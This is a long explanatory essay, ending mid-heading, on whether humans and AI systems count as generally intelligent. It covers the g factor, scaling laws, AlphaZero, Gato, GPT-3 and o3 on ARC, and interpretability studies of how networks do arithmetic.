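*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites abilities that evolution never selected for as evidence. Its page on general intelligence has the example of a peregrine falcon, which can dive at 240 miles an hour, and a sperm whale, which can dive miles below the sea's surface. Neither could survive in the other's place, but humans go faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale in vehicles they designed. Their ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, so humans can't have inherited instincts for building submarines.

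Most children learn to read if someone teaches them, even though natural selection had little chance to prepare anyone for it. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until the last two centuries most people's ancestors were illiterate. Because individuals learn to read, this example avoids an objection a sceptic could raise about submarines, which is that thousands of people built them over generations and most humans who ever lived built nothing of the kind.

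Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave a large set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks about the physical world and better than both kinds of ape on social tasks. If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better on all the tasks. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have a special set of skills for learning from others and sharing knowledge in groups.

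*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* notes that the children were toddlers, while the chimpanzees were on average ten years old. We can therefore infer little from the result about what the children would be able to do later. It does suggest that what sets humans apart early in life is fairly specific. But this skill opens up many others, because a child who can learn from other people can learn almost anything that somebody nearby knows. Herrmann told the Los Angeles Times, in *'Cultural intelligence' gives toddlers advantage over chimps*, that people need these social abilities to acquire mathematics and language.

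If that is right, human intelligence is general even though its origin is specialised. Goldfeder and colleagues could accept all of this and describe it as specialised adaptation.

### What test scores have in common

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated, such as finding synonyms and rotating shapes. He proposed that a single factor, g (for general intelligence), explains the pattern.

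To find such a factor, statisticians look for the weighted total of the test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between people as possible. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) says the factor usually accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human scores. For five tests with a correlation of 0.4 between every pair, the share is (1 + 4 × 0.4) ÷ 5, or 52%. This calculation uses only the correlations. Kovacs and Conway (2019) point out that a general factor follows mathematically whenever all the correlations are positive, so finding one can't explain why they are positive.

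An example shows how a strong general factor can appear without any general ability. Suppose three unrelated mental processes, A, B and C, vary from person to person. One test depends equally on A and B, a second on B and C, and a third on A and C. Each pair of tests shares one process, so every correlation is 0.5. A single factor then accounts for two-thirds of the variance, even though no process contributes to all three tests.

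Kovacs and Conway hold a more detailed theory of this type. They think most tests draw on a group of processes that control attention and keep track of goals. Someone weak in these will do badly on both verbal and spatial tests, because losing track of the task spoils both. The scores of someone strong in them depend more on specific verbal or spatial skills. This would explain why correlations between tests are weaker among people of high ability. On their account, g resembles socioeconomic status, which summarises a person's income, education and position but doesn't cause them.

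The correlations could also develop as abilities help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations, and a child who reasons well can work out more words from context. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) describes a model in which abilities start out with unrelated limits and become correlated as they develop. Its simplest version predicts exactly the same pattern of correlations as a single underlying factor, so scores from one occasion could not distinguish the two explanations.

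*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took vocabulary and reasoning tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People with higher scores in one ability gained more in the other. A model in which each ability helps the other grow fitted these changes better than a model with a single factor. This is good evidence that such mutual help is real, though the study covers only two abilities over a short period.

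The g factor is derived from differences between people, so it doesn't measure what everyone shares. Every car in a race has wheels, so wheels don't explain why some cars are faster, even though no car could move without them. Similarly, humans might learn to read using one shared mechanism or fifty, and g would look the same either way.

### The same analysis for language models

Researchers have applied these methods to AI, with language models in place of people and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in place of mental tests. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found that one factor accounted for about 66% of the variance among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research group Epoch AI used a wider range of tests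 and found that one factor accounted for about half the variance.

These figures are at least as high as the human ones, but differences in the language models' ages and sizes could be producing the correlations. Similarly, in a school with pupils aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with skill at arithmetic because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will differ on almost any task.

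Krakauer tried to allow for this by subtracting the general rise in scores over time. For 19 models on five benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90% of the variance before the subtraction and 77% after it. Release date therefore can't be the whole explanation, but models released in the same month can differ greatly in size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such data is largely a proxy for size, and found that a statistical model that treats size separately fits the scores better and does not require that factor.

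Krakauer also reports that the general factor is weakening as companies specialise. It explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those from the following six months. Each figure comes from only seven models, so the drop may not mean much. His other evidence of specialisation is mostly a product of his method. After he removes the general factor, most of the remaining scores are negatively correlated. Removing the factor is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average, so a model that scores above its average on one test must score below it on others. With five tests, this alone makes the typical correlation about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24.

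Epoch AI found a weaker second factor in its own data, and Anthropic's models scored highest on it. They did well at carrying out tasks on a computer and less well at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI offers two explanations for the main factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds. Epoch AI took the second factor as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. It suggests that a better test would be an unusual task that developers hadn't prepared for.

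### How much of the dispute is verbal

Much of the disagreement is about the word "general". LeCun, Hassabis, Richards and Byrnes all accept that people can't learn everything, that they can learn far more kinds of thing than a chess engine can, and that machines beat them at many particular tasks. LeCun calls such a creature specialised, while Hassabis calls it general. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they are arguing about a word, and reply that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, because researchers who take humans as their model of generality may settle for copying them. That is a sensible reason to choose a different goal, but it isn't evidence that human abilities are narrow.

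Some of the disagreement is about facts. If skills mostly share their underlying parts, as Byrnes supposes, then a system that gets better at some of them should get better at others without further work. If skills mostly compete for resources, as Goldfeder and colleagues expect, then teams of specialists should keep outperforming general systems, and each new ability will need its own resources. The evidence from people doesn't settle this, because the same test scores are consistent with one shared ability, several overlapping ones, or many that strengthen each other as they develop.

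People may be unable to learn some functions, and they may consist of many specialised parts, so neither trait shows that a machine isn't intelligent. A very big function made of specialised parts could still be generally intelligent. But the argument that people are specialised doesn't show that Deep Blue is generally intelligent. However specialised Carlsen is, he can learn to drive, and a chess engine with nothing in it but chess couldn't, even if it were a thousand times bigger.

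## What happened when narrow functions were scaled up

Engineers made a chess machine hundreds of times faster, and it could still only play chess. ChipTest, built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s, searched about 500,000 positions a second. Deep Blue, which grew out of the same project, averaged 126 million a second in its longer searches during the 1997 match against Garry Kasparov.

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a design in which more hardware could improve the machine only at chess. Each of its 480 special chips held an eight-by-eight grid of circuits that represented the board. Other circuits scored positions using about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king or a rook on the seventh rank. The engineers could change how much each feature counted, but they couldn't add features to a finished chip. The chips of an earlier machine couldn't recognise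 bishops on opposite colours, which make a draw much more likely, so the engineers added a software patch that slowed the whole system. After Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, they decided that it searched well enough and spent most of their time before the rematch on how it scored positions. Some of the new features corrected faults they had noticed in the lost match, so even its progress at chess came partly from what people had learned.

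### A learning method that spread to other games

DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned Go from records of human games, and its successor AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, or Japanese chess. The resulting program, AlphaZero, started with no knowledge of each game except its rules.

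AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search uses these to explore promising continuations, and usually ends up with better move probabilities than the network began with. The program plays both sides of a game this way, then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)<sup>2</sup> − Σ π log p

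where z is the actual result, v is the network's estimate, π is the search's probability for each move and p is the network's. (A further term keeps the network's numbers small.) If the network estimated 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first part is 0.64. The second part is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program similar in design to Deep Blue. The fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, although it examined only about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

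*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) then introduced MuZero, a program that did not need to be given the rules. MuZero learns to predict the rewards, good moves and likely outcome that would follow a series of possible actions. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and beat the previous best method at 42 of 57 Atari video games.

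Silver and colleagues used one method, AlphaZero, to train a separate network for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a program can be both general and strong, which is true of the method but not of any single network. The chess network can't play shogi, and by itself it is as narrow as Deep Blue. MuZero also used different networks for different games. Each AlphaZero network also needed a lot of training, with 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions.

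### Six hundred tasks in one network

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained a single network, DeepMind's Gato, on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures, chatting and stacking blocks with a robot arm. They converted all the data into sequences of numbered items called tokens. A piece of a word became one token, as did a button press or the force on a robot's joint, which they rounded to one of 1,024 levels. The network learned to predict the next piece of text or the next action, mostly from recordings of specialist programs.

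Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 tasks, on a scale where 0% is random behaviour and 100% is the specialist's performance. The tasks were less varied than their number suggests, since 254 of them took place in one simulated 3D world.

Reed and colleagues also tested whether training on some tasks helped Gato learn others. They left four tasks out of the training data, trained smaller versions of Gato on different selections of the rest, and then gave each version a limited number of demonstrations of a missing task.

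| Missing task | What earlier training did |
|---|---|
| Swinging a pole upright on a cart | All the data together helped most; images and text alone didn't help |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | All the data together helped most, by a smaller margin; images and text alone did harm |
| Foraging for apples in the 3D world | Training in the same world was enough; images and text alone also helped |
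| Atari boxing | Nothing helped, and a network with no earlier training did best |

Their explanation is that the 3D world looks fairly natural, so practice at captioning photographs helps there, while the boxing game looks unlike anything else in the data.

The clearest benefit came in a test on a real robot. The only stacking in Gato's original training data was of red blocks on blue ones. After training on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, it succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained on those demonstrations alone succeeded once in 200 attempts. The comparison somewhat favours Gato, because it also received simulated demonstrations of the new task. Its original training already included stacking blocks, so the result doesn't show that training on captioning or Atari helped.

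Sharing a network across tasks could also make it worse at some of them. Gato matched or beat the average human at 23 Atari games, but a network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average human at 44. A review of the field, *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), concluded that Gato didn't fully benefit from sharing. Later systems did better. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes an agent that started from a network already trained on text and images and matched or came close to specialists at several kinds of task.

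O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?* asks whether a machine would need thousands or millions of tasks to count as generally intelligent. If general intelligence means handling tasks that nobody fixed in advance, no number of practised tasks is enough by itself, and the four missing tasks are more informative than the 604 practised ones.

### Predicting the next word

A language model's first task is also to predict tokens, but only in text. Training adjusts the network's numbers, θ, to reduce

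L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p<sub>θ</sub>(s<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub>, … are the tokens of a text, T is the number of tokens, and p<sub>θ</sub> is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A token given a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token given a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. The average is called the loss. The text contains grammar, arithmetic and French, though the formula has no terms for them.

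Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss falls as networks grow. They trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, and found that with plenty of text the loss was close to

L(N) = (8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> / N)<sup>0.076</sup>

where N is the number of parameters. Doubling N lowers the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. Going from ten million parameters to a billion raises the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric average) from about 3.4% to 9.3%. A similar formula relates the loss to the amount of text. The shape of the network, such as whether it was deep or wide, made little difference.

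Kaplan and colleagues also found that bigger networks needed less text to reach the same loss. This is relevant to Chollet's measure, on which a system scores higher if it gains more skill from the same training. At least for predicting text, bigger networks learned more efficiently and also reached a better final result.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) uses a formula that combines model size with the number of training tokens, D:

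L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

E is the loss that would remain however large the network and the data, since nobody can always predict what a writer will put next. Of the other two terms, one shrinks as N grows and the other as D grows, so a huge network with too little text does badly, and so does a tiny network with unlimited text. According to the formula, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher would have done better with about 40 billion parameters and more text, using the same amount of computation.

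These formulas summarize experiments, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating them as universal laws. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the combined formula's predictions get worse the further a model is beyond those used to fit the formula. Even an accurate prediction of a model's loss wouldn't show which tasks the model could do.

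### Tasks set by a few examples

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested OpenAI's GPT-3, a network with 175 billion parameters, on tasks specified only in the prompt, usually with 10 to 100 worked examples followed by a new case. Its parameters stayed fixed, so any learning had to happen while it processed the prompt.

Some tasks were artificial and unlikely to appear in the training text. In one, the researchers inserted a random symbol or space between each pair of letters in a word, and GPT-3 had to recover the word.

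| Task | Instruction only | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted symbols | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restore a word whose letters have been cycled round | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Restore a reversed word | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The rise from left to right in the first two rows is evidence that GPT-3 used the examples to work out what to do. It may have failed in the last row partly because tokens often cover several letters at once, which hides the spelling.

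With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers without error and got 80% of three-digit sums right, but only about 10% of five-digit sums. A table of answers to every three-digit sum would need only a million entries, so its size doesn't rule it out, as it would for conversation. Brown and colleagues therefore searched the training text for 2,000 of their test problems and found only 17. They searched for only two ways of writing a sum, so they could have missed others. But GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which is a mistake in a procedure and not one we would expect from a table.

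GPT-3 was much weaker at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Brown and colleagues did not settle whether it learned new tasks from the prompt or recognised tasks it had seen in training. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a study in which Lu and colleagues attribute such results to a combination of learning from the prompt, memory and knowledge of language. Even if they are right, a system trained on one narrowly stated task became able to attempt many others.

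### Whether abilities appear suddenly

A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10% of three-digit sums right, so the full model's ability to do them seemed to have appeared suddenly. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected similar cases and called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the suddenness came from the way researchers scored the answers.

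If a five-digit answer counts as correct only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time will get 3% of answers right, assuming its errors are independent. At 70% per digit it will get 17%, and at 90% it will get 59%. The score stays near zero and then rises quickly, even though the skill improves steadily. GPT-3's score on three-digit sums rose from under 10% to 80% with a single step up in size. By the same rough reasoning, its accuracy per digit rose from at most 46% to 93%, which is a smaller jump but still a large one.

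The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that the measure of suddenness used in this debate can miss obvious jumps. In its example, four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The measure divides the total rise of 85 points by a typical step of 10, which gives 8.5, below the threshold for emergence.

Other researchers replaced all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones and still found jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability that models gave to the correct option on two sets of multiple-choice questions. That probability began to rise only once the models' loss on ordinary text had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared networks that differed only in their random starting values. On sums longer than those in training, the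 results fell into separate clusters, even with a continuous score.

Sudden abilities are compatible with smooth scaling laws. If a network acquires thousands of small skills, each suddenly but at different times, its average loss can still fall smoothly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) discusses this explanation and reports sharp gains in particular abilities while the overall loss declined steadily. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains why some abilities seem to appear suddenly, but not all of them. That seems right, so a smooth loss curve is a poor guide to when a model will be able to do a particular task. The larger models did become better at the tasks, whether or not the choice of score made the improvement look sudden.

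### How much ability prediction can demand

Predicting text is easy to describe, but Yudkowsky argues that doing it perfectly would take more ability than the people who wrote the text had. Someone who writes a number followed by its prime factors can start with the factors and multiply them. A predictor sees the number first and has to find the factors, which is much harder, as in Aaronson's example. It also has to anticipate experimental results that scientists reported only after running the experiment. And a writer may spend hours on a passage that the network has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Yudkowsky concludes that training on human text doesn't limit a system to human ability, and that a system that became very good at the task probably wouldn't think as people do.

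This argument is a good answer to the claim that a text predictor can't surpass the people who wrote its training text, but it is less useful for predicting what a real network will learn. If rock-paper-scissors players could see their opponent's next move in an unbreakable code, perfect play would require breaking the code, but a player could still win a third of the games by choosing at random. Similarly, a language model can greatly reduce its loss by getting better at ordinary sentences without learning to factorise large numbers. It may also gain much of its ability by copying steps of reasoning that people wrote down.

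Chess shows the difference between predicting moves well and playing well. A network trained only on games between people learns to predict human moves, including the bad ones, and Stockfish would probably beat it easily. If the game records name the winner before listing the moves, prompting the network with a win for White might produce better moves. But the training loss doesn't reward the network for finding a winning move that no human would play.

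### A curve through known points

Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* gives a less flattering description of deep learning models, calling them "big, parametric curves fitted to large datasets". A simple example is a curve that approximates the squares of numbers with straight lines between the known squares of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10. Between those points, the error is never more than 0.25. But if the last line continues to 20, it gives 290 instead of 400. With ten times as many known points, the largest error between them falls to 0.0025, but the answer for 20 only improves to 299.

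Chollet argues that a language model stores a vast number of facts and small text-processing programs, and that a prompt acts as an address that retrieves some of them or a blend of them. As evidence, he says early versions of ChatGPT replied that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, which is the answer to the familiar trick question about one kilo of each.

The programmer Zack M. Davis also describes deep learning as function approximation, and proposes calling neural networks "multi-layer parameterized graphical function approximators". He thinks that words such as "training" encourage people to imagine a wild animal when they should be thinking about how a network's outputs relate to its data. One of his examples is a DeepMind program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games. It adapted an older method that kept a table of how good each action was in each situation.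 In Pong, six numbers describe the positions of the paddles and the position and velocity of the ball. Even with each number rounded to one of 100 values, the table would need a trillion rows, and most situations would be new to the program. DeepMind replaced the table with a neural network, which could treat similar situations alike.

Davis finds it surprising that very big networks generalise at all. A network with more parameters than examples could fit every example and produce nonsense elsewhere, and networks that are only slightly too big often do. Much bigger networks often generalise better, and Davis suggests this is because they can find simpler rules that fit the same examples.

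Davis says functions are so general that he can't rule out a network implementing an agent, so he doesn't claim that function approximation precludes intelligence. Critics complain that the phrase "function approximation" makes people think of drawing a line through dots, although any computer program can be described as a function.

The same difficulty affects Chollet's description. GPT-3 accepted prompts of 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, which allows more than 10<sup>9,600</sup> different prompts. Almost every long prompt is new, so whether it lies near a known point depends on what the network treats as similar. A network that groups sums by the digits they share will make mistakes on new sums, while one that groups them by the procedure that solves them can move from one sum to another in the way people normally call generalising. Researchers have to look inside the network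 to find out which is happening, because calling it a curve doesn't settle the question.

### Training for right answers

Chollet's stronger evidence comes from his own ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. Language models grew about 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, but those without further training in reasoning improved only from 0% to about 10% on the original puzzles. He estimates that a reader of his book would easily score above 95%.

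Developers had already used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network according to rewards, to make language models follow instructions. From 2024 they also used it on a large scale to teach reasoning. A model writes out a long attempt at a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a mathematics exercise or a piece of code. The training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Unlike training to predict human text, this method rewards a correct solution even if no person would have written it. DeepMind had made a similar change when it moved from training on human games to self-play.

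In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model of this type, scored 76% on the puzzles at about $200 per puzzle, and 88% at more than $20,000 per puzzle. Chollet called this the first sign of genuine fluid intelligence in an AI model, though he objected to the cost. He credits adaptation during the test, such as searching through possible lines of reasoning, rather than the size of the network.

The change also weakens some of his other arguments. He writes that language models add numbers unreliably because a fixed chain of smooth transformations is bad at carrying digits. But a model that writes out its working can add one column at a time, like the person with Levesque's pamphlet, and use the result of each step in the next. The language models of 2026 also prove new theorems, which is hard to call retrieving something familiar unless "retrieving" includes combining known methods in new ways.

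### Size alone and size with variety

GPT-3 and Deep Blue suggest that making a system bigger broadens what it can do when its training already covers many kinds of problem. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3 on the same mixture of text, and the largest could do tasks that the smaller ones could not. The variety of text was the same for all eight, so the larger size accounts for the broader ability. Deep Blue's hardware covered only one kind of problem, and making it bigger did not make it broader.

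Variety isn't enough by itself either. A system that combined AlphaZero's separate chess, shogi and Go networks, with a switch to choose between them, would be three times as big and play three games, but it would be no better at learning a fourth. This fits Chollet's claim that no collection of separate skills adds up to general intelligence. The claim applies less clearly to a network that uses the same parameters for many tasks, because what it learns from one can help with another. Gato shows that this happens only sometimes, and that tasks can compete for capacity when the network is small.

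Earlier models had grown enormously on varied text and made little progress on the puzzles, so neither size nor variety accounts for o3's results. The training method changed with o3, as did the amount of computation the model could use on each problem.

We can't completely separate these causes, because developers usually increased size, data and computing power together. A cleaner experiment would be to train networks of equal size on narrower and broader selections of data, then test them on tasks in neither selection. The tests on four tasks left out of Gato's training come closest to this, and the broadest training did best on two of them.

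## What trained networks compute inside

A table giving the remainder when the sum of any two whole numbers from 0 to 112 is divided by 113 has 12,769 entries. A small neural network could memorise them all, so the size calculations that rule out a table for conversation don't rule one out here, and correct answers don't show how the network produces them. To find out, researchers can examine the network's internal activity, propose a mechanism, and then change part of the network to see whether its answers change as predicted. If Block is right that intelligence depends partly on how a system processes information, these experiments provide relevant evidence that performance tests can't.

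### A delayed switch from memory to rule

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to fill in missing entries in tables. Most of the tables used modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division, as on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

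In one experiment, a network was trained on half the entries in a table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 training steps, but showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about 100,000 steps. It needed close to a million to get almost all of those right. Power and colleagues called this delayed improvement "grokking". They had deliberately lengthened the delay by leaving out weight decay, which steadily pushes a network's parameters towards zero during training. On another task, adding weight decay more than halved the number of examples the network needed to generalise, compared with most other settings.

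Not every table led to grokking. With the rule x<sup>3</sup> + xy<sup>2</sup> + y modulo 97, the network only memorised the examples, even when it was trained on 95% of the table. It might have found the rule if training had continued past 100,000 steps, but it fit the examples without finding it.

### One sum on five dials

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what one of these networks had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using about 3,800 of the 12,769 pairs of numbers, and it eventually got nearly all the others right by treating numbers as rotations.

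The sum of 50 and 90 is 140, or 27 modulo 113. A dial with 113 evenly spaced marks can show the same result if its hand moves 14 marks for every unit. For 50, the hand moves 700 marks, which is six full turns and 22 marks. For 90, it moves 1,260 marks, which is eleven full turns and 17 marks. Together, the two rotations leave the hand at mark 39. Moving the hand for 27 also leaves it at mark 39, because 27 × 14 is 378, which is three full turns and 39 marks.

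The network represents each rotation by the cosine and sine of its angle, and its later layers combine them using a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Here x is 70.1° and y is 54.2°, so the result is 0.341 × 0.586 − 0.940 × 0.811 = −0.563, the cosine of the angle at mark 39. A similar rule gives the sine.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's mark and the hand. 27 scores 1, but 35, whose mark at 38 is right next to 27's, scores 0.998. To separate them, the network uses five dials whose hands move different distances per unit, and adds up each answer's scores.

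| Marks moved per unit | Score for 27 | Score for 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

The real network gives some dials more weight than others, but 27 is still the only answer on which all five agree.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five dials from the network's output made its predictions much worse. Removing everything except the five dials reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest had been making the predictions worse. When they replaced the activity of 433 of the network's 512 neurons (the units that combine its inputs) with values from simple trigonometric formulas, the network's accuracy didn't change.

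The same measurements at earlier stages showed that the network memorised the training examples during its first 1,400 passes through them. Over the next 8,000 passes the rotation mechanism grew, though results on unseen sums hardly changed. Weight decay then removed most of what the network had memorised, and its results on unseen sums suddenly improved. The network moved from something like a table to a compact rule because the rule worked with smaller parameters, which weight decay favours. The number of parameters stayed the same throughout, so the change didn't come from making the network bigger.

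The result was still a very narrow system. It had no symbol for any number above 112 and could do nothing except add.

Later work has found both the same method and different ones in other networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same method in a network that works with images of numbers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that changing the training settings can lead a network to learn a different method for the same sums.

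Multiplication looked less orderly at first, because networks that had learned it seemed to use every possible frequency instead of a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the order in which researchers had arranged the numbers. Modulo 7, for example, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 6 is the third power and 4 is the fourth, their product is the seventh. The powers repeat every six, so the seventh equals the first, which is 3, the remainder when 24 is divided by 7. When the researchers arranged the numbers by power, the network's activity again showed only a few frequencies, because it had turned multiplication into addition. Activity that looks disordered may therefore follow a simple procedure that nobody has yet described in the right terms.

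### Rules of thumb in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find the parts that mattered, they replaced one part's activity with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how far the answer shifted. In Llama3-8B, the model they studied most closely, the parts they found accounted for 96% of its performance on these problems. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough.

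Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and made every number in that range more likely. Suppose a second neuron makes numbers ending in 8 more likely, and a third does the same for numbers from 155 to 165. No single neuron singles out the answer, but 158 is the only number that all three make more likely. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules of thumb. They matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule.

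To test the idea, they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy, which had been 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points on problems the rule applied to, and by less on other problems. Then, for individual problems, they switched off neurons for several of the rules that applied. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons for rules that didn't apply. In another of the models, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero. The rules had built up gradually during Pythia's training, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier mechanism in the way the dials replaced memorised answers in the small network.

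This is good evidence against a table of separate answers. About 500,000 sums of two whole numbers have a total of no more than 1,000, and each neuron contributed to a great many of them. The evidence against a more unified procedure is weaker. Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of rule by looking for patterns that people would recognise, and counted a neuron as a match if the overlap was above 60%. The models also received numbers such as 226 as single tokens, which hides the digits that the school method needs. The researchers acknowledge that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

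Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give an account closer to the dials. They found that three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also used, each represent a number by its position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, and along a line that tracks its size. Together these form a kind of helix. In one test, they changed the first number in a sum given to GPT-J, then inserted the model's representation of the original number, which raised the score of the original answer. Inserting an approximation built from nine helix components had 86% as much effect, compared with 73% for nine components from a standard statistical summary. The helix did worse than the summary on three of the other five tasks, including division by 5, so it doesn't capture everything about how the model represents numbers.

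The two accounts are partly compatible, because a neuron that responds to sums ending in 8 can be described either as following a rule of thumb or as reading a dial with ten marks. But GPT-J got only 80.5% of sums of numbers below 100 right, so if it uses a rotation procedure, it does so much less reliably than the small network did.

### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers built a substitute for part of the model out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing. They then traced how the features affect each other.

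"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the total, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get about 92. The other handles only the last digits, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

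When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the rough path stayed mostly intact and the model answered 98, as expected if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. But when they suppressed the features for a final 9, it answered 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 would have given 92. The experiment is stronger evidence that there are two separate paths than it is for any exact account of what happens in each.

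The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year of publication. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where it helped predict when a measurement would end. Gato's training on some tasks helped it with others, as the last section described. Here the tracing identifies a particular part of the model that several tasks share, including tasks that people probably wouldn't classify as addition in advance.

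When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. People explain addition this way in writing, but the tracing showed that the model had used a different method. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of how it did a sum in one step.

These traces are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They also traced a substitute model, so the most important evidence comes from changing features in the original model and seeing how its answers change.

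### A board recovered from lists of moves

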